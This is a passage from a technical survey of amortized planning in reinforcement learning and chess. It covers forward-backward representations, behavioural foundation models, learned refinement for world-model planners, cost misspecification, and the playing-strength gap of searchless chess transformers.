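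In the paper's experiments, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved during training. The researchers had ensured that the input could express the test objectives by using the distances to all 12 targets as features. In a second environment, the rewards for three classes of objects changed every 20,000 steps. The method earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier approach that also reused old policies, although the agent in this environment kept learning on each new task.

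Barreto and colleagues later showed that some guarantee still holds when the features can't express the reward exactly. The reasoning from the previous section gives a simple version. If the true reward differs from an expressible one by at most δ at every step, the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) greater than under the expressible reward.

### Forward-backward representations

A library of separate policies becomes unwieldy when there are many possible objectives. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) instead uses one network that takes a description of the policy as another input, but the user still has to supply the features. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation also learns the features, using experience without rewards.

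The method trains two networks. The forward network F(x, u, z) takes a state, an action and a list of numbers z that identifies a policy. The backward network B(x′) takes a state that the policy might reach later. The policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(x, u, z)·z. Training adjusts both networks until

F(x, u, z)·B(x′) ≈ M(x, u, x′) / ρ(x′),

where M(x, u, x′) is the expected number of future visits to x′ under π_z, with later visits discounted, and ρ(x′) is how often x′ appears in the training data.

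When someone specifies a reward r, the program computes z as the average of r(x′)B(x′) over the training data. It then runs π_z with no further learning. If the approximation above is exact, the value of π_z under this reward is

Q(x, u) = Σ M(x, u, x′) r(x′) = Σ F(x, u, z)·B(x′) ρ(x′) r(x′) = F(x, u, z)·z,

with the sums running over all states x′. So π_z always takes the best action according to its own value function, and a policy with that property is optimal. In contrast to successor features, the policy changes along with the objective.

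Touati and Ollivier also bound the effect of imperfect training. If, for every starting state and action, the approximation error for the new reward's policy averages at most ε over the data, then the policy's regret is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. For example, with ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the regret is at most 0.3.

The length of z limits which rewards the planner can tell apart. In the corridor, five numbers are enough to list the reward for entering each cell. Suppose instead that z is a single number and B is −1 for cell 0, 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. If the cells are equally common in the data, a reward at cell 4 gives a positive z and a reward at cell 0 gives a negative one. Equal rewards at both ends cancel, so the planner receives z = 0, as it would if there were no reward anywhere.

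Touati and Ollivier expect a short z to preserve broad patterns of reward and blur local detail. With a z of 25 numbers, their agent in a grid maze often stopped right next to its goal. With the best lengths they tried (up to 200), the agent matched methods designed for reaching goals on tasks with a simulated robot arm and the game *Ms. Pacman*. They could also add forbidden states after training by subtracting a multiple of B for those states from z, or send the agent to the nearer of two targets by adding the targets' values of B. They showed example paths for both but did not measure success rates.

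*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee, because ε cannot reach zero when z is too short.

Training is also circular, since F has to predict the visits of a policy that F itself defines. On a problem with only three states and three actions, the networks had not converged after 100,000 steps. It is not known whether the method converges in general.

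Zheng and colleagues' alternative predicts visits under the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. In the corridor, data from a robot that always goes right would give the planner no reason to turn left in cell 2. Data from a robot that moves at random would give it one, because a random walk from cell 1 is more likely to reach cell 0 soon than one from cell 3. The alternative converged on the small problem. On standard benchmarks, it raised the average score on four tasks for a simulated quadruped from 246 to 645, while the score for a two-legged walker fell slightly, from 400 to 379. Zheng and colleagues compared it only with other methods of the same kind, so the results rank the methods but don't measure their amortization gaps.

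### What the learned features leave out

Researchers call this approach zero-shot reinforcement learning and call the trained systems behavioural foundation models. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that once someone specifies a reward, the agent must produce a good policy by elementary computations, without further planning or learning.

Most of these systems approximate the requested reward by a weighted sum of learned features and run the policy for that approximation. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if training is perfect and the features can express the reward exactly, fitting the weights by least squares recovers the reward and the resulting policy is optimal. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues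 (2026) stress that the choice of features determines the rewards for which near-optimal behaviour is possible. Their method trains features to predict what happens next, with a penalty that keeps the features different from one another, and it matched or surpassed more complex methods.

Some objectives are not sums of rewards. Suppose the corridor robot starts many times from cell 2 and should finish at each end half the time. Equal rewards at both ends make every split equally good, and unequal rewards favour one end, so no reward makes the even split the unique best choice. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the agent must imitate an expert that visits the points on a line equally often. The program draws 1,024 candidate values of z, predicts which states each policy would visit, and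 keeps the candidate that scores best on the objective. Because this search happens at run time, the planner is no longer fully amortized.

The weights also encode the environment's dynamics. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one built for a given dynamical system. A new z can change such a model's objective to saving fuel, but it can't update the dynamics to account for a closed bridge.

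### Shares of reference performance

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) compares a planner of this kind with agents trained for each task. The planner, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with a 358-dimensional state and a 69-dimensional action. It combines a forward-backward representation with about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The tests covered 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 recorded motions that the model had not trained on. For each reward function and pose, the planner was compared with an agent trained from scratch using TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

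| Test | Reference, trained on each task | Share reached, base model | Share reached, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | TD3 | 61% | 72% |
| Closeness to target pose | TD3 | 69% | 84% |
| Success in reaching pose | TD3 | 48% | 67% |
| Closeness to recorded motion | Goal-GAIL | 80% | 96% |
| Success in following motion | PHC | 88% | 89% |

The base model has 25 million parameters and the larger one 288 million. Tirinzoni and colleagues report an overall share of 73.4% for the base model. This figure averages seven measures, four of which are for following motions, the task on which the model does best. Giving rewards, poses and motions equal weight lowers the average to about 68%. As with any gap measured against a reference solver, the true gaps could be larger.

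Part of the shortfall in reward is deliberate. During training, the policy network maximized F·z plus a second term that favoured moving like the people in the recordings. Changing z changes the requested reward but not this preference, which is fixed in the weights. Some of the model's regret, when measured by the requested reward alone, therefore comes from the mismatch between the two objectives. In a comparison by 50 human evaluators, Meta Motivo and TD3 had similar success rates on the reward tasks, even though TD3 earned more reward. The evaluators found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%.

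The model reportedly struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of its recordings, though a larger network might help with crawling. It also can't navigate or handle objects. Its input describes only its own body, so no choice of z can represent an objective such as picking up a box.

The method computed z and ran a 300-step episode in about 12 seconds. A planner that searched with the exact simulator earned about 18% more reward but needed at least 30 minutes.

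### Goals written in words

Language models are the broadest case, because they take the objective as text. A dispatcher can ask for few left turns, an early finish or a detour past the bakery without anyone designing a separate input for each. But stating an objective doesn't guarantee a good plan for it, as the earlier grid experiment with the useless key suggests.

A direct test keeps a familiar planning problem but changes its goal or one of its rules. For example, a researcher could ask a model to build a tower of blocks, then ask again with a rule against placing red blocks on blue ones. Scoring the second plan under both versions would help show whether the model was still pursuing the familiar task or had failed more generally, as this kind of comparison did in CoinRun.

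When a planner fails on a task with an altered rule, there are several possible explanations. The model may have misinterpreted the rule, which researchers can test by checking whether its finished plans obey it. The altered task may also be harder. Researchers can use a reference solver to measure how much longer the shortest plan has become, although length is only a rough guide to difficulty. It is harder to check whether the task falls outside the range of the training data. If nobody outside the developer knows what the data contains, researchers can't tell whether the task is beyond that range or merely recombines familiar parts.

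Written-out reasoning complicates the comparison further. A model that answers immediately produces its plan much as a fully amortized map does. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can restate the goal, propose a plan and check the plan against the goal before answering. It also gets more computation, which could help even without checking. A higher score with reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model's immediate answers have adapted to the new objective. Measuring that requires scoring the immediate answers separately on the same altered problems.

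## Planners that consult the objective while they run

The courier firm could also use its network only to propose a first route and have a second program improve it. The program tries changes to the route, scores each one by the firm's objective, and keeps those that help. When the firm switches from minimizing time to minimizing fuel, a programmer replaces the objective without changing the network. The network will still propose a fast route, but the second program can turn it into one that uses less fuel.

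At x = 1, the straight line x − 1/6 returns 5/6, so its regret is 3.36 when the target changes from x² to −x². Each gradient step of size 1/4 on the new objective halves the distance to the new target, which divides the regret by four. After four steps the regret is about 0.013, less than the line's gap of 1/36 (about 0.028) on the objective it was trained for. But if the refinement program still uses the old objective, the same steps move the output y toward 1, and the regret rises toward 4.

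### What refinement can remove

Amos credits two papers from 2018, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Marino and colleagues, with proposing semi-amortized models for variational inference. In the version by Kim and colleagues, ordinary gradient steps follow a learned starting point. These steps remove the part of the gap that local adjustment can reach. For example, the objective

f(y) = (y² − 1)² + 0.2y

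has a valley near y = 1, where the cost is about 0.20, and a deeper one near y = −1, where it is about −0.20. If the network predicts 0.5, its gap is 0.86. Gradient descent takes the solution to the nearer valley and stops there, with a gap of 0.40. Removing the rest would take a different starting point, so the quality of the first guess still matters. An approximation gap also remains, because the refined solution has to come from the same allowed family.

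Marino and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a learned update rule. This rule can reach a local minimum in fewer steps. Its steps don't have to lower the objective, so in principle it could also learn to jump from one local minimum to another. However, the rule is also an amortized map and can fail on unfamiliar problems, as the learned optimizers did. Amos finds that the most successful semi-amortized methods learn only the starting point or a few components of the update, such as the step size of a standard solver. Networks that produce the whole update can be unstable and overfit badly.

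The later policy method by Marino and colleagues refines only the current action. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, point out that the later actions in its simulated futures still come directly from the policy. Their planner, RP1, refines a sequence of 25 actions together. It simulates the sequence with a world model, estimates how many steps would remain to the goal, and computes the gradient of this estimate with respect to the actions. A network then receives the plan, the estimate and the gradient, and returns a better plan. The network gets no other information about the task, so it has to learn how to improve plans in general.

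RP1 simulates 9 plans per decision, while the strongest conventional planner in the comparison simulates 9,000. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a goal 25 steps away, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes and the best competitor in 80.0%. (Doing nothing succeeded in 56%, because the cube was often already close enough.) But RP1 has to be retrained for each world model and each goal distance. A hand-written gradient step can be applied to any smooth objective, whereas a learned step may work only for objectives whose values and gradients resemble those in training. A planner with access to the objective at run time can therefore still need retraining when the objective changes.

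When actions are discrete, there may be no gradient to follow, so planners usually use tree search instead. A search of depth d tries sequences of d moves, sums the discounted rewards along each, and adds a learned value for the final state, called a leaf. It can correct a bad first guess even when the best move is very different from that guess. Its remaining errors come from the world model and the leaf values.

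If every leaf value is within ε of the correct one, discounting reduces its effect on a move's score to at most γ^d ε. The search might overrate the move it picks by this much and underrate the best move by the same amount, so

loss from the chosen move ≤ 2γ^d ε.

With γ = 0.9, about seven more steps of search halve this bound. With γ = 0.99, it takes 69.

### Searching with old values at the leaves

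In the five-cell corridor, the reward has moved from cell 4 to cell 0, but the stored values for cells 1, 2 and 3 are still 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose a programmer adds a search that uses the new reward but keeps the old values at the leaves. The scores from cell 2 are as follows.

| Search depth | Left | Right | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Right |
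| Two steps | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 | Left |

One step of search doesn't reach either end of the corridor, so the planner chooses its move using the old values, without the new reward. With two steps, the search finds the reward of 1 for entering cell 0. It also finds that entering cell 4 now earns nothing, so after a first step right, the best second step is back to cell 2.

The planner with one-step search doesn't even reach the old goal. In cell 3, it computes that entering cell 4 is worth nothing and returning to cell 2 is worth 0.81, so it returns. In cell 2, it moves right again. It alternates between the two cells forever because its value estimates still include a reward that no longer exists.

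The search must therefore be deep enough to reach the new reward. If the robot is in the middle of a corridor of 101 cells and the reward is at one end, the search needs a depth of 50 steps. There are about 10¹⁵ sequences of 50 moves, but a program can avoid searching most of them by merging sequences that lead to the same cell.

Even if the search finds the new reward, the robot may not go to it. Suppose entering cell 0 earns only 0.5 and the robot is in cell 1. A one-step search scores left at 0.5 and right at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot walks away from the only reward in the corridor. Deeper searches discount the old values more heavily, but the robot turns left only when the search is at least seven steps deep. The best sequence that starts with a step right still scores 0.53 at six steps, but only 0.43 at seven.

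One remedy is to set all the leaf values to zero. The robot in cell 1 would then take the reward at once, but a two-step search from cell 3 would find no reward in either direction. The other remedy is to relearn the values under the new reward, which repeats much of the original training. AlphaGo's leaf values don't have this problem, because the rules for winning at Go stay the same.

### A planning cost that misleads the search

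The corridor's rewards are known exactly, but a robot that plans from camera images usually has to estimate how close a predicted state is to its goal. LeWorldModel (Maes et al., 2026) converts each image into an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. The planner scores an action sequence by the squared distance between the embedding predicted for its end and the embedding of a goal image, where a smaller distance is better. It searches for a good sequence with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws 300 random sequences, simulates them, keeps the 30 that score best, and draws new sequences similar to those. It does this 30 times.

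Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of this system in TwoRoom, where an agent has to reach a target position and may need to go through a door between two rooms. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Errors in the world model's predictions seem unlikely to explain the drop, because the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even 75 steps ahead the prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

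The problem was the cost, which rose with true distance at short range, levelled off at about 80 units, and fell slightly at distances above about 120. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving away, and 26 of the 37 failed episodes ended farther from the goal than they began. Yet a simple linear formula could recover the agent's position from the embedding almost exactly.

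Singh left the encoder and predictor unchanged and tried two other objectives. One was the distance between positions decoded with the linear formula. The other was the number of steps between two images, as estimated by a small network trained on the order of frames in recordings.

| Planning cost | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between embeddings | 94% | 26% |
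| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 98% |

The estimated number of steps was a less accurate measure of straight-line distance than the decoded positions were, but it led to better plans. For pairs of points the same straight-line distance apart, the estimate was 24% higher on average when the wall separated them. The agent has to walk around the wall, so the estimate is closer to the quantity the planner needs.

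The original system's regret thus came mostly from a mismatch between its cost and the objective of reaching the goal. More searching with the same cost would not have removed it. The result is convincing for this one model, since with the estimated-steps cost it reached 37 distant goals that it had missed with the original cost, and missed only one that it had reached. It is unclear how far the result generalizes, because the study covers one simple environment, with 50 episodes per entry and one training run for each of its four models.

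The ranking of the costs also changed on the weights released with LeWorldModel. Planning with the original cost reached 14% of distant goals, compared with 70% for decoded positions and only 34% for estimated steps. The small network that estimates steps is itself an amortized map, and it faced a distribution shift because it had learned from real embeddings but had to judge this model's less accurate predictions. Its error was 74% higher on predicted embeddings than on real ones. Adding predicted embeddings to its training cut this gap to 11%, and the 34% success rate comes from that improved version.

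Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a useful distance between embeddings. Suppose two goals have embeddings that differ from the current embedding by (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. If the encoder now multiplies the first coordinate of every embedding by 3 and the predictor is adjusted to match, every prediction is as accurate as before. But the goals are now at distances 3 and 2, so the second is closer.

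Their experiments only partly support Singh's diagnosis. In TwoRoom, with LeWorldModel and goals 100 steps away, using a learned estimate of the remaining steps as the cost raised CEM's success from 13.3% to 73.0%. With PLDM, another world model, success fell from 52.0% to 49.3%. In Reacher, where a simulated two-joint arm has to reach a target pose, the learned cost lowered CEM's success from 80.3% to 63.3% under the stricter success criterion. A learned cost helps most when the distance between embeddings poorly reflects how far away the goal is, and it can add errors when that distance already works.

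### LePlanner

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces CEM's thousands of simulations with a few learned refinements. A network proposes 25 actions in five blocks of five, and LeWorldModel, with its weights frozen, predicts the state after each block. The network then uses these predictions, along with their differences and distances from the goal, to correct all five blocks together. After three corrections, the robot executes the first block and plans again from a new image.

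LePlanner needs 20 world-model predictions per plan, one for each of the five blocks in four versions of the plan. CEM needs 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000. LePlanner was trained on the objective, with gradients passing through the frozen world model to the controller. Training used recorded actions only to identify and penalize unfamiliar actions, never as targets.

The first version's training objective scored only the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped object into a target pose, this version succeeded in 88% of episodes when it executed all five blocks of its plan before replanning, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Each new plan was set to reach the goal five blocks later, even when the goal was one block away, so the controller kept postponing its arrival, much like the robot with one-step search. Allowing four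 times as many steps made no difference.

The goals in training came from later frames of the same recordings, so Bansal and colleagues knew how many blocks away each goal was. They changed the objective to score the distance to the goal after that many blocks, and the success rate with replanning after every block rose to 94%. They also rewarded staying at the goal after arrival, but their tests showed that the improvement came from the change in timing.

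| Task | Replanning after each block | Executing the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100% | 100% |
| PushT | 94% | 88% |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 82% | 92% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for PushT, but according to an appendix, this is the best pair of results from eleven random selections of test problems. The average over the eleven was 94.5%. Each selection contained 50 episodes, and the researchers warn against counting differences below about eight points as results.

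By that standard, LePlanner was no better than CEM on PushT when CEM ran on the schedule that suited it better. CEM succeeded in 90% of episodes when it executed the full plan, and in only 34% when it replanned after each block. LePlanner's clearer advantages are that it works with either schedule and needs much less computation. On PushT it was 36 times faster per episode than CEM with frequent replanning and 7 times faster with full plans.

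LePlanner can accept a new goal image, but its weights still contain assumptions about the objective. The network learned to correct plans that end too far from a goal. Its input can't specify that the block should stay away from one corner, so adding that constraint would probably require retraining. With CEM, a programmer could add a penalty for that corner to the cost and run the same search.

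### Whether more refinement helps

A semi-amortized planner can use more computation by taking more steps. LePlanner's controller was trained with three refinements, and these reduced the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan by a factor of 3.9. When the controller ran for longer, the predicted cost improved up to the fifth refinement and got worse from the sixth. Gradient descent with a suitable step size doesn't get worse in this way, but a learned rule isn't guaranteed to avoid it when run for more steps than in training.

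Even when more steps lower the predicted cost, the robot may not perform better. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, tested this on PushT with a learned update rule of 1,505 parameters. Eight scenes and two related versions of LeWorldModel's predictor gave 16 contexts. In each context, Chen replayed the same first ten commands and then gave the next planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates. All later decisions used 8, so any difference in the outcome had to start with that one decision.

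The three settings succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 contexts. The extra updates did not turn any failing episode into a success, and all the changes occurred in one scene. The table shows the chosen plan's predicted cost and the episode's outcome in that scene.

| Predictor | 4 updates | 8 updates | 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 19.7, success | 10.3, failure | 10.3, failure |
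| Second version | 21.7, success | 21.7, success | 7.5, failure |

In both rows, the plan with the lower predicted cost led to failure. This shows that such failures can happen, but the study is too small to show how often. The two affected contexts aren't independent because they share a scene. If the eight scenes were a random sample, one affected scene would be compatible with a true share from 0.3% to 53%. Different scenes might have produced identical results for the three settings. The study also has a single author, one task and one small update rule, and Chen cautions that one example can't establish a general mechanism. The cause could be the predictor, the cost, the contact between pusher and block, or later decisions.

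The update rule was also a weak planner. On 16 other scenes, it solved 8 in 59 seconds of planning and encoding time. The released LePlanner solved all 16 in under 6 seconds, and Adam solved 7 in 218 seconds. This is outside support for LePlanner's results, though Chen could not rule out that some of the scenes were in the released models' training data. The planners also differed in size, training data, objective and starting point, so the comparison doesn't show why LePlanner did better.

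### Why a better optimizer can do worse

Amos warns that optimizing a learned Q can exploit its errors. A better optimizer may therefore perform worse on the real system. The optimizer looks for the action with the highest estimated value, which can be high because the action is good or because Q overestimates it. A more thorough search will find more of these overestimates.

Suppose a robot has one familiar action with a true value of 1, which it estimates correctly. It also has many unfamiliar actions with a true value of 0, and its estimates for these have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unfamiliar action has a 2.3% chance of appearing better than the familiar one. An optimizer that compares the familiar action with one unfamiliar action earns an average reward of 0.98. With ten unfamiliar actions, it makes the wrong choice 21% of the time. With a hundred,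 it does so 90% of the time, and its average reward falls to 0.10, even though the average estimated value of the action it chooses has risen.

The earlier bound for a changed objective, the gap plus 2ε, also applies to this problem if ε is the largest error in the learned cost. Better optimization reduces the gap but does not change ε, which has to cover every solution the optimizer might consider, including strange ones unlike any in the data used to learn the cost. A fully amortized policy may avoid many of these because its outputs resemble those it produced in training.

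Overestimates can accumulate during training. A value network learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so an overestimate that the policy finds can carry over into the training targets for earlier states. Amos notes that ordinary policies can also exploit such errors early in training, and that iterative policies make the problem worse. This may help explain why the smaller amortization gaps that Marino and colleagues measured had so little effect on the final policies, although their experiments don't isolate this cause.

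World models have exploitable errors too. Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures with the cube and found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. A plan with such a grasp gets a very low predicted cost, and better search would only find more plans like it. The researchers instead ran the planner, added the resulting episodes to the world model's training data, and retrained both the world model and the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. They say this reduces the exploitation without eliminating it.

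Another remedy is to penalize unfamiliar actions, as LePlanner's training does. In a test with the earlier training objective, removing the penalty raised the share of unfamiliar action blocks from 19% to 65%, but success hardly changed (50% against 52%). Unfamiliar actions are a warning sign, but they were mostly harmless on this task.

### Detecting a poor solution

A system that consults the objective can also check its answers. Amos suggests scoring each prediction and passing the poor ones to a slower solver. If the network takes a millisecond, the solver takes a second, and 2% of predictions fail the check, the average time is 21 milliseconds plus the time spent checking. The system would keep most of the speed of amortization and avoid its worst errors, including those on unfamiliar problems. Some semi-amortized methods have a similar safeguard, which limits how far a learned update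 can depart from an algorithm known to converge.

A score alone doesn't reveal the gap, since a 62-minute route might be the best one available that day. For some objectives, though, the gradient supplies the missing information. If f curves upward with a second derivative of at least m everywhere, then

gap ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (2m).

At x = 2, where the straight line returned 11/6, the slope of (y − x²)² is −13/3 and m is 2. The formula gives 4.69, which equals the gap, without using the best solution. When an objective has several valleys, a small slope doesn't guarantee a small gap. In the earlier example, the solution near y = 1 has a slope of zero but a gap of 0.40.

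The check also has to use the right objective. A perfect map for the target x² returns 1 at x = 1. The old objective has zero slope at that output, so the check gives a gap of zero. With the new target −x², the slope there is 4 and the formula gives a gap of 4. If the firm now cares about fuel but the check still measures minutes, the fastest routes will pass however much fuel they use.

When the objective is a learned estimate, a check that uses the same estimate repeats its errors. Chen's failed plans had better scores than the successful ones, so a check based on those scores would have accepted them. An independent check could compare the world model's predictions with what happens after the robot executes part of the plan. This works when mistakes are reversible, as they usually are in TwoRoom, but it detects an irreversible mistake only after the damage is done.

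Passing a problem to a slower solver also doesn't help if that solver uses the wrong cost. CEM is the slow, thorough method for these world models, and with the original cost it failed to reach 37 of Singh's 50 distant goals.

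## Chess networks that choose moves without search

In chess, outsiders can inspect every part of an amortized planner. The context x is a position, the solution y is a move, and the objective is the negative of the chance of winning after that move. Strong engines can serve as reference solvers, and researchers can give the network any unfamiliar position and see which move it picks. Memorized answers help little because almost every game soon reaches a position the network has not seen.

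### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of Stockfish's play a network could reproduce without searching. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions, and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values.

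Each action value is the estimated percentage chance of winning after a move. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts this to a percentage. A level position is worth 50%, an advantage of one pawn 59%, and an advantage of three pawns 75%. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict this percentage from a position and a move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest prediction. It never examines the opponent's replies. (This rules out only an explicit search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of look-ahead inside a network of another engine, Leela.)

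### The gap in playing strength

Elo ratings measure playing strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and 91% for an advantage of 400. In a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, the largest network's rating was 2299 and that of the engine that had labelled its data was 2711. At this difference, the network would score about 9% against the engine. Ruoss and colleagues also used 10,000 puzzles that require a whole sequence of correct moves. The network solved 95.4% of them and the engine 99.8%.

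Neither comparison gives the amortization gap directly. ChessBench records the engine's value for every legal move in its test positions, so the gap can be computed as the average difference in value between the best move and the network's move. The paper's four measures (agreement with the engine's first choice, agreement with its ranking of moves, puzzles and Elo) don't include this average, but the ratings suggest its rough size. An expected score of 9%, compared with 50% in an even game, means the network loses about 41 percentage points more than the engine over the whole game, or about one point per move in a game of 40 moves.

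The network can fail to win even when the gap is zero on every move. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, the label is 100% whether the mate takes three moves or five. The network may therefore keep switching between winning plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this in games against humans and bots. If the network's top five predictions all exceeded 99% and Stockfish confirmed them, the program played Stockfish's top move, so its play in won positions was not fully amortized.

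Stockfish, the labelling engine, is also an imperfect reference solver because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. When it could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves as its search required, about the same total time, its rating rose to 2935, which increases the network's shortfall from 412 points to 636. Better labels might not have helped the network much, though. In tests with a smaller network, giving Stockfish ten times as long per move left puzzle accuracy about the same (83.3% against 84.0%).

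The form of the labels mattered more. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network by behavioural cloning, using only the engine's preferred move in each position. Another network, trained on action values (the engine's evaluation of each legal move) from the same games, was 492 Elo points stronger. Much of the gain came from having about 30 times as many examples, but with equal numbers it was still 252 points. Behavioural cloning data doesn't show how much worse the other moves are.

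The network is often described as playing at grandmaster level because its Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against humans, but it was only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because humans resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, the two groups' ratings are poorly matched, and bots punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks and note that nobody has tested one at the slow time controls needed to settle the claim.

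### Adding search to the same network

Stockfish and the transformer differ in many ways besides search, so comparing one engine with and without search better isolates the effect of search. This comparison is possible with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas. As in AlphaGo, a policy network and a value network guide the search, which adds positions to its tree one simulation at a time.

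Ruoss and colleagues tested each engine in three ways: playing the policy network's top move, playing the move that leads to the best position according to the value network, and searching with 400 simulations.

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Searching with 400 simulations added 440 rating points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. The share of puzzles solved rose from 95.9% to 99.6% for Leela and from 82.0% to 95.6% for AlphaZero. Since the weights stayed the same, these gains are lower bounds on how much the networks lose by choosing moves without search, because 400 simulations are far from exhausting the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses much more search with its own network, which is rated 1,658 when it plays from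 the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

A good network without search can still match a weaker one that uses it. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the engine ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its search but took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the paper's own networks, using a single pass per move, finished 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search.

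### Stronger networks since 2024

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) achieved the strongest searchless results on Ruoss and colleagues' rating scale. Their transformer takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares based on the position. They trained a 191-million-parameter version on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. They then ran a new tournament, fixing the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299.

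| Network | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation per move (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value of each move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

Chessformer's policy was stronger than the older network while using about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Choosing moves with its value predictions instead raised its rating by 92 points. This was still 245 points below the engine that provided the labels in 2024, though the comparison is approximate because no searching engine played in the new tournament.

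The network's design seems to account for part of the improvement. A convolutional network from the Leela project, with slightly more parameters than Chessformer, rated only 2168 when it chose moves by value. The Leela network rated 2418 in the earlier tournament was evidently a different one. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a Leela network with the same label, T82, as a transformer.

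Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer's policy further. They point out that training a network to imitate a search does not train it to play well without one. The training games were also produced by the search, so the network, which is weaker without search, will reach different positions from those it was trained on, a form of distribution shift. They fine-tuned the policy on games against itself, rewarding wins instead of imitation. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 points, though they caution that choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the gain.

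A copy of the network fine-tuned on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of the puzzles in a larger test set, compared with 93.9% for the original, but its rating was 258 points lower and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. A puzzle is a position where one move is much better than the rest, and most positions in a game are not like that. High puzzle accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a small average amortization gap in ordinary play.

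The difference between two ratings is meaningful only if both come from the same group of opponents. CHSM8 rates Ruoss and colleagues' networks against Stockfish on another scale, and gives 2505 to the one with 270 million parameters and 2584 to the one with 136 million, whereas the larger network was 40 points ahead in the original tournament. On the rating list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish stood at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, both with search. Subtracting 2466 from either figure therefore doesn't measure the amortization gap.

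### Positions removed from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied distribution shift by filtering ChessBench so that they knew which kinds of position the network had never seen. They removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions, those in which a player had three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become another piece. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the rest by behavioural cloning.

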